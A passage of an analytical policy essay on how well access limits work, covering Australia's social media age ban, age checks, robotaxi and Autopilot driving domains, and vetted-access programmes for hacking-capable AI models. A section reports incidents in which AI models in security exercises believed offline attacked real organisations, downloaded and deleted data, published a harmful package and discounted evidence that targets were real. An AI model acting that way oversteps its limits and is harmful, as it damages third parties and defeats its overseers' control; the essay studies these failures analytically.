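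There were signs that children moved to other services. More of them used Pinterest and BeReal, which the regulator had not listed as restricted, but use of Reddit also rose even though it was on the list. Daily messaging rose much more than social media use fell, so children who gave up social media can't account for the whole rise. Those who lost their accounts but kept watching may have started messaging friends elsewhere because they no longer could on the platform. The start of a new school year may also have contributed.

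Children did not report using AI chatbots significantly more often. This only slightly eases the concern that restricting social media will send children to AI companions, because few of them had stopped using social media and freed up time for something else.

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4% said the rule had not affected them. A small number felt less connected or found it harder to communicate, while others described better relationships or less pressure to be online. Leaving social media could still affect wellbeing, because the survey averages would barely change if few children left. If 3% of children stopped using it and their wellbeing improved by half a standard deviation, a large effect, the average would rise by 0.015 standard deviations. The smallest statistically significant change in an average in the survey was 0.09.

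Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The change appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center asks in *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* whether children are telling their parents less or parents are checking less. Some parents may also have become reluctant to tell a government survey that their child was still on social media.

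If children are hiding their use, the net-effect formula leaves out some harm, because it assumes that continued use of a restricted service is as harmful as before. A girl who hides her account may also hide that a stranger is sending her messages. About 95 of every 100 users are still there, so an increase of just over 5% in the average harm to each would cancel the benefit of the other five leaving.

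The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. If children want accounts mainly because their friends have them, these changes could eventually make younger children less eager to join.

The survey has no comparison group. The children were a little older the second time, and older children normally have more accounts, so the rule may have reduced account ownership by more than the 10 points measured. But some children may have stopped admitting to accounts they still had.

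### Would stricter enforcement make a big difference?

Supporters of age limits can reply that these results reflect weak enforcement and are weak evidence about the idea itself. The Australian survey gives them a lot of support. Children who still had an account could give more than one reason, and 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37.1% said the account already listed an age of 16 or over, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% mentioned a VPN. The regulator blames the platforms, and Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center calls the fall in accounts "real, but partial".

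Existing age checks are often poor. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, surveyed 154 adult sites in four European countries and found systemic weaknesses in their checks.

The American browsing data allow a rough guess at how much more full compliance would reduce viewing. Of the time people had spent on compliant sites, 60% continued through VPNs, 20% moved to other sites and 20% stopped. Suppose every adult site had complied and all users had responded in the same way, except that nobody could switch to an unrestricted site. Total viewing would have fallen by 20% if the people who would have switched had all used VPNs instead, or by 40% if they had all stopped. So the reduction might have been two to four times the 10% that Brown and colleagues found, but most viewing would still have continued. Even these estimates may be too high, because people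 have more reason to use a VPN when they can't switch to an unrestricted site.

A similar calculation for Australia gives a smaller effect on use. Among children who had already lost their accounts, 3 in 13 had stopped using the platforms. If the platforms had closed every remaining account and the same proportion of those children had stopped, use would have fallen by about another 10 percentage points, to roughly 72%. The fall might be larger, since children enjoy a platform less once all their friends have left. Closing accounts could also prevent some harms to children who keep using the platforms, because they can't post or exchange private messages without an account.

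Few Australian children used VPNs, but most didn't need them to get around the block. The high use of VPNs in American states suggests that people may turn to them when a block is harder to ignore, although the American users included adults. VPNs are most useful against a rule that applies in one place, so they should help less against a chatbot company that checks every account wherever its owner lives. A teenager can still switch to another company's chatbot, and a stricter check may encourage that.

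Stronger checks also burden the people who pass them. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, point out that a check should be effective without invading privacy or excluding people unreasonably, and that these demands often conflict. To keep out a few million children, a large service may have to ask many more adults for face scans or identity documents, and some of those adults have no suitable document.

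Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, rejects the approach more broadly. US states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and Ambrose argues that many copy ineffective age checks and bans from social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, which would let children keep the benefits of chatbots. But parental controls work only if parents know what their children use, and in Australia, a third of the parents whose children had recently used social media did not know about it.

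Enforcement is getting stricter, which should make the argument easier to settle. Meta has agreed to detailed requirements for identifying children as part of a legal settlement, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026). Australia's regulator moved towards enforcement on 31 March 2026, while the three-month survey was still under way. It also scheduled surveys for six, twelve and twenty-four months after the rule began. If weak enforcement explains the early results, account ownership should fall sharply in those surveys, though whether use also falls is more important.

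## Accidents in systems confined to set conditions

Limits meant to prevent accidents, unlike age limits, usually don't have to work against people who want to get around them. Self-driving cars are the best test of whether this makes such limits more effective, because US regulators have required companies to report crashes since 2021, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also publishes how far its cars drive. The evidence on AI agents is mostly companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

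### The operational design domain

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, stayed off freeways from 2021 to 2024, and the cities they served had hardly any snow.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains the standard levels of automation. With a Level 2 system, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. A Level 4 car needs no supervision, but only under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves under all conditions, do not exist yet, so every driverless taxi is limited to set conditions.

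A robotaxi company owns its cars and controls their routes, so a passenger cannot take one onto a forbidden road. The owner of a Level 2 car decides when to switch the system on, unless the software blocks it. In both cases, limits on weather are harder to enforce than limits on location, because a map is enough to keep a car off a freeway, but a person or the system has to detect that a street has flooded.

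### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Waymo's own researchers published the latest peer-reviewed comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the government. It bases the human rate on police reports and state estimates of miles driven, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

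Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87–99%), and 91% fewer that set off an airbag (76–98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or no other vehicle were also significantly rarer. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo has since extended the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The reduction varied a lot by type of crash. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had about 169 rear-end injury crashes, and Waymo had 88.

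*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check by IIHS. Robotaxi companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report to the police, so the researchers read each incident description and kept only the crashes a reasonable person would have reported. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (60–75%).

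The two groups agree closely on the overall fall in injury crashes but disagree about how often people have them:

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | The same, Waymo | Waymo's reduction, Teoh and colleagues | The same, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 76% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 77% | 65% |
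| All cities studied | 1.49 | 3.77 | 81% | 82% |

Waymo multiplies the figure for human drivers by about 1.5 to account for the third of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas. The two analyses also cover different periods. The fivefold disagreement about San Francisco is still uncomfortable, but on either set of figures Waymo's cars had at least 65% fewer injury crashes in each of the three cities.

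### Other reasons for a low crash rate

These studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in roughly the same place. Measuring the effect of the limit would require comparing Waymo's cars inside their permitted area with the same cars outside it. The cars might do far worse on unfamiliar roads. They might also do just as well, since a computer can't be drunk or fall asleep, in which case the limit prevented no accidents.

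Easier roads could account for some of the difference. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's were. Crashes at lower speeds injure fewer people, but dense city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo's area was not easier in every way.

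Rear-end crashes suggest that how the cars drive also matters. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. Easy roads alone should have reduced both by similar amounts. These percentages are based on 2 and 13 Waymo crashes, and the second reduction could be due to chance.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern using crash reports from every robotaxi company. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

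Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, another paper by Jang (2026), describes an insurance study which suggests that this explains little of the difference in injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the latest models. A company that services its own fleet may also keep brakes and tyres in better condition than private owners do, and none of these studies separates the effect of maintenance from that of the software.

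Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, which left fewer people who could be hurt. In the comparison of crash types, Jang estimated that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone. Empty cars can't explain the whole safety record, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer, and airbags in Waymo's cars inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

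Confining a system to a narrow domain does not guarantee safety. Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, drove mostly in San Francisco, and 88% of its reportable driverless crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. It stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the same year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise did not publish enough mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate.

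### What happened when Waymo's area grew

Waymo's crash rate on ordinary streets did not rise as the limit on its driving loosened, which suggests that the limit was not the main thing keeping the rate low. Its driverless miles in San Francisco grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, and in Los Angeles from 140,000 in 2023 to 5 million in 2024. Teoh and colleagues found that its crash rate across all cities fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate barely changed.

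Waymo's later figures support the same conclusion. Waymo had reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over its first 170.7 million miles, to December 2025. Subtracting the December totals from the June 2026 totals leaves about 64 injury crashes in the newest 100 million miles, compared with about 361 expected for human drivers, which is also a reduction of about 82%. In the meantime, the company had joined up its San Francisco Bay Area service and added airport trips, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

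But Waymo chose where and when to expand, presumably once it thought the cars were ready, and it kept changing the software. A steady crash rate could therefore mean that the limit was never needed or that the company lifted it at the right moment. Because the software changes, Jang's insurance paper treats each release as a new risk. It also points out that more than 90% of the 116 million miles it analysed came from three metropolitan areas, so the results don't transfer directly to a city with different junctions, weather and numbers of pedestrians.

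Waymo's expansion onto freeways was a bigger change than adding streets, and it had more problems. By May 2026 Waymo had freeway routes in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to Tolomia's *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (2026). S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo recalls 3,900 self-driving vehicles over software flaw in construction zones* reports more than a dozen events in California and Arizona from early April. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* cites regulatory filings showing that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. Some then travelled through closed lanes at freeway speed, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

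Waymo suspended all freeway rides on 21 May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* noted that service on surface streets continued. Opening the freeways exposed a fault that city driving had not, which is the best evidence that the old boundary had been preventing something. How much harm it prevented is unknown, because these events were not necessarily crashes and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare its crash rate there with human drivers'.

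Waymo issued another recall in May after the weather limit failed and cars drove into flooded roads. It paused service in Atlanta while it worked on the software. The cars entered the floods because the software did not reliably detect the water, not because anyone had decided to extend the domain. Pausing service across a whole city is a crude remedy, but it doesn't depend on the cars detecting water.

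### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, while the driver supervises. US safety investigators examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, found 467 that fitted three patterns:

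| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off the steering without realising | 111 | 0 |

The slippery-road crashes are the ones in which drivers used Autopilot in conditions Tesla had advised against. The car did not prevent it, and the investigators concluded that the system's controls did not do enough to ensure appropriate use.

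Most of the deaths had more to do with drivers' attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examined 109 frontal crashes with adequate records and found that in 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. The agency also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined a capable system with weak checks on the driver.

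A stricter limit on conditions could therefore have prevented at most 145 of the slippery-road crashes and, on these figures, none of the fatal ones, unless it had also kept Autopilot off some of the roads where the frontal crashes happened. Even 145 is too high, because some of the drivers would have skidded on the same wet roads without Autopilot. NHTSA could not say how often cars using Autopilot crash per mile, because Tesla learns mainly of crashes severe enough to set off devices such as airbags, and airbags go off in only about 18% of police-reported crashes.

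Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update meant to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer when the system was on. By July 2025 all but about 29,000 cars had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

Installing the update did not guarantee that a limit was enforced, because part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse that part. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation after 20 crashes of the same three kinds in updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

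Twenty crashes in about four months is about five a month, down from the roughly 18 a month that NHTSA counted in the last year of its earlier investigation. But this is weak evidence that the update worked, because many cars had the update for only part of those four months and crash reports arrive late.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Tesla drivers could know that they were ignoring the company's advice, but in four accidents with Anthropic's Claude models, the people in charge thought a limit was in force when it wasn't. Anthropic described three of these accidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its fuller assessment in September added the fourth and changed part of the explanation.

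Each accident happened during a security exercise in which the model had to find information hidden on another machine. The prompt described the machines as part of a simulation with no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models reached real organisations' systems and treated them as legitimate targets.

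In one accident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had mentioned the access but not the deletion in its July account. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

The instruction about the internet did not enforce any limit, and it probably made matters worse in two ways. It gave the models a reason to dismiss signs that their targets were real. Anthropic also wanted to measure what the models could do without the safeguards that come with its released models, and its trust in this limit led it to leave those safeguards off. The company wrote that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

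Anthropic first described the accidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it thought the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. A model's caution is therefore a poor substitute for physically disconnecting it from outside systems.

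Anthropic believes none of the four accidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, because the models could not have reached outside systems without a connection. In the accident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, by contrast, there was a barrier, and the models found a flaw in it.

A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, so such accidents seem to be rare. But Anthropic has not said how many exercises had an open connection and ended harmlessly. Estimating the risk of leaving a connection open would require that number.

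Anthropic stopped all its security exercises on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since strengthened its test environments and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards, so that live data should actually be out of reach, not just described that way in the prompt. Isolation doesn't help when testers choose to connect a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions.

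### Where the accidents go

Unlike misuse, accidents shift to another system or method only when people take an ordinary task there, so the net effect of a limit depends on how many people switch and how dangerous the alternative is.

Robotaxis are an example of a system that is safer than its alternative, human drivers. By Waymo's figures, taking a million of its miles off city streets would prevent 0.67 injury crashes, but human drivers covering the same distance would cause 3.77. That makes *m* about 5.6 in the net-effect formula, so the restriction does more harm than good if people drive more than 18% of those miles themselves. The real threshold is higher because robotaxis drive some miles empty, and nobody would need to replace those. If half the miles were empty, the threshold would be about 36% of the remaining miles. Trips that passengers took by bus or skipped would not count toward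 the threshold.

Waymo makes a similar argument against delay, citing a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The company profits from early release, and the argument works only where the cars are already safer. Nobody yet knows whether they are safer on freeways, so it is unclear whether the May suspension moved passengers to safer or more dangerous rides. Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis could reduce or even reverse their benefit by increasing traffic.

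The alternative to using Autopilot is the same person driving the same car unaided. Without reliable crash rates for either, it is unclear whether a lockout would reduce crashes or increase them.

If a security exercise was never supposed to use the internet, disconnecting it takes away nothing the testers wanted, so they have no reason to look for a riskier way to do the work. The choice is harder when they want the connection to make a test more realistic. An isolated test may miss a danger that then appears after release, when many more people are using the model.

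## Programmes that give powerful models only to vetted users

A company whose new model is exceptionally good at hacking can release it to everyone, keep it to itself, or let defenders use it first. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose the third option in 2026. They have to keep out attackers who want access while admitting enough defenders to make the effort worthwhile.

### A head start for defenders

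Attackers especially value software flaws that the maker doesn't know about, because no fix exists for them. A powerful model helps both attackers and defenders find these flaws, but defenders take longer to benefit because they have to write a fix, test it and get users to install it, while attackers can use a flaw straight away. If defenders get the model a few months early, they can fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have found with it.

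Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the gap between the best models and those anyone can get an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare. Giving defenders access first therefore assumes that attackers will catch up, and its benefit depends on how much defenders repair before then. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models may not be far behind.

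### When staged access pays

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs any flaws it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one to break in. Policymakers can vary how long the bank has the AI model to itself and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

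If the bank pays for none of the harm, it has little reason to search for flaws. Raising its liability makes it search and repair more, but an attacker who expects quick repairs has a reason to hurry, because a flaw is useful only until the bank repairs it. Suppose full liability would make the bank spend another $10 million on defence, and this would cut expected losses by $15 million if the attacker carried on as before. If the attacker hurries and losses fall by only $8 million, the extra defence costs $2 million more than it saves. Gans finds that partial liability can therefore be the best policy, even when the bank has a head start.

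While the attacker lacks access to the model, the bank can repair flaws before any attack begins. A longer head start therefore makes strong incentives more useful, and Gans finds that liability should be at least as high as under a shorter one. In his main case, where the bank has little exposure to begin with, full liability is best if the head start is long enough.

But everyone else has to wait for the model. Suppose each month of waiting costs them $4 million, while the bank's repairs save $9 million in the first month, $5 million in the second and $2 million in the third, as flaws become harder to find. The best head start is two months, because a third would cost more than it saved. If waiting cost $10 million a month, the developer should release the model to everyone immediately. If the savings always exceeded the cost, the developer should never release it to everyone else.

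In Gans's model, too, withholding, staged access and immediate release can each be right. The case for a short head start and weak liability is stronger when wide availability is more valuable. If AI makes searching more productive for both sides, staged access becomes worthwhile in more situations, but the head start need not be longer.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) takes a similar approach but makes the AI developer a third player. The developer moves first and has to balance the public's welfare against its own income when choosing a release policy, which determines what the attacker and the defender can each do. Both models simplify in ways that matter in practice. A real developer may fail to keep attackers out, and real defenders may find flaws much faster than they can repair them.

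### Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. They could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

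On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among the new members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

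A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing members Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as the same model, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos. The public could now use the model but not all of its hacking abilities, so keeping the restricted abilities from attackers depended on the safeguards as well as the vetting.

In August Anthropic also began offering Mythos's results to customers who could not use the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers cannot ask the model for an attack. This approach restricts what people can do with the model rather than who can benefit from it, and it can serve far more defenders than individual vetting.

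Anthropic reorganised access again on 6 October. Security professionals now apply to a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.2:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including volunteers who maintain open-source software | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether suspected flaws are real | No default limit |
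| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by staging attacks with permission | Developing attack tools and using them in authorised tests | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The highest-risk tests | Up to 25 |

An individual applying for Anthropic's Defense Access tier needs a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team applicants must also carry out background checks, use devices the organisation controls and provide evidence of their testing work. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities.

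Anthropic monitors members by keeping their data, by default for 30 days for Mythos, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Staff can review activity that automated systems flag, and the company can withdraw access. Some organisations that were already exempt from data retention can remain so, which leaves Anthropic less data to inspect if one of their employees misuses the model.

The programme began with about 50 chosen organisations, and six months later any individual security researcher in a supported country could apply to join. The lowest tier still excludes the most dangerous work, but its identity check is much lighter than the selection process for Glasswing's first members.

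### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI has admitted individuals to Trusted Access for Cyber since launching it on 5 February. At launch, the company combined identity checks with automated monitoring for suspicious activity and offered security teams $10 million in credits. Members still could not use its models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. By April the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview at the time.

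The levels of access differ mainly in what the model refuses to do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write code to exploit it. With trusted access, the same model wrote the code and a test server to try it on, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, did attempt the live test. OpenAI said this version was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to secure their accounts with phishing-resistant logins.

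In August OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak, and it uses a system called Trusted Access for Cyber to decide who may use them. Daybreak Blue provides general models with looser safeguards, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends it for most defenders. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security work. The newest, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, was released on 5 November, and OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits.

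The two Daybreak tiers give very different levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported how often each version answered a set of advanced security requests, such as how to get around a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2% and the Red model 95%. Passing the check for Blue therefore gave a defender almost no extra help with this kind of work. Blue is meant for more routine tasks, which these requests did not cover, but the figures suggest that counting the members of such a programme can greatly overstate how many have access to its strongest abilities.

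### From suspected flaws to patches

Anthropic published Glasswing's first results on 22 May. Its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. The numbers shrank quickly from there:

| Stage in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
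|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the assessors also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and about 1% of the serious flaws the model suspected. Some maintainers asked for reports straight away, so 175 suspected serious flaws skipped the assessment stage and went directly to them.

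Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count. Many reports were recent, and the industry's convention allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Others were overwhelmed, and a few had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can put paid staff on their own code, whereas much open-source software depends on volunteers. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model in a version released shortly before.

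The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on 8 June that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Independent tests make that hard to accept. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, it was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Schneier's complaint about the data was stronger, because although Anthropic had good reason not to describe unpatched flaws, outsiders needed some way to check its totals.

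Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws later made a partial check possible. Nearly five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the ledger for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Anthropic had by then claimed 26,153 findings, of which the ledger listed 2,736. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those listed, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Another 2,096 had reached maintainers but were not marked as fixed, and most of the rest had not yet reached them.

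Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, more than twice the number in the ledger but still only 1.6% of all findings. Neither number can be compared with the 75 patches in May, because that count included only serious flaws.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of assessed findings were real, since the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This doesn't refute the claim, because reports that fail may be quicker to close than reports that need a repair. The 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries make up 9% of the ledger, which fits the 91% figure only if maintainers accept nearly all the entries still waiting.

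His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging, because it means Glasswing's headline numbers probably overstate how many serious flaws it found. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In 18 other cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, which shows one drawback of a long queue.

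These counts show that Mythos found real flaws and that some makers fixed them. Without a comparison group, they can't show how many of the same flaws people would have found anyway with public models. Mozilla's comparison suggests that the newer model made a big difference, but that model searched a different version of Firefox, and staff may have spent more time on the search.

### Why a repaired flaw is not a prevented attack

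Repairing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found and used it, the victim installs the repair, and the attacker doesn't use another flaw instead. Few flaws meet the first condition. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that by late October 2026 attackers were known to have used only 2.4% of the flaws that Glasswing's main firms had published in the 27 months before the launch. The share could be much higher once attackers have models like Mythos, which is the danger the head start is meant to reduce.

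A repair can also endanger people who don't install it, because publishing the flaw shows attackers where to look. There is no reliable forecast of how many attacks would happen without the programmes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI's exact effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown, and that better detection could explain some of the recorded increase.

Mosk's study is the best evidence on Glasswing because it has comparison groups. He followed 13 firms with access (IBM and the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic) from October 2025 to September 2026. He compared the number of flaws published in their products with the number for 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the number for the Glasswing firms rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. The rise was greatest for flaws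 that could do the most damage. When he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are mostly smaller and must follow strict national rules on reporting flaws. Mosk therefore repeated the analysis with 26 large firms from other countries, stopping in May because some of them may have gained access in June. The rise in this comparison was only about 40%. The shorter period probably explains most of the gap between the two estimates, since the rise relative to the Chinese firms was also only about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

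It's less clear that Mythos caused the whole increase. Staff at the average Glasswing firm went from finding about 4 published flaws a month to 32, which is strong evidence that access helped. But the increase in staff finds made up only about a third of the total rise, or two-fifths on a looser count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, although independent researchers had no access to Mythos. Some of the outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members. Others may have used public AI models or paid more attention to these firms' products after the publicity, in which case the comparison with Chinese firms would wrongly credit Mythos with their finds.

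Makers repaired reported flaws at least as quickly after the launch as before, so the extra work doesn't seem to have delayed the repairs that Mosk could observe. He could not see the thousands of flaws that companies had found but not yet published, where a backlog would build up.

The share of published flaws that attackers used within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number they used did not measurably change. The share can fall simply because firms publish more flaws. For example, if attackers use 14 flaws whether firms publish 1,000 or 2,000, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.7%. Mosk points out this problem and says his counts could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

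The result shows no sign so far that publishing so many more flaws gave attackers a lot of new opportunities. It also doesn't show that the head start failed. Attackers had probably prepared most of the unknown flaws they used between April and September before the programme began, so a benefit would take longer to appear.

Mosk also found that the benefits may have spread to other companies. He followed 7,237 outside researchers, many of whom earn rewards for reporting flaws. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products outside China. They seem to have moved to products where they did not have to compete with Mythos. The absolute numbers are small, about one fewer flaw in Glasswing products every two years for the typical researcher in this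 group, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

### Unauthorised access and the missing misuse rate

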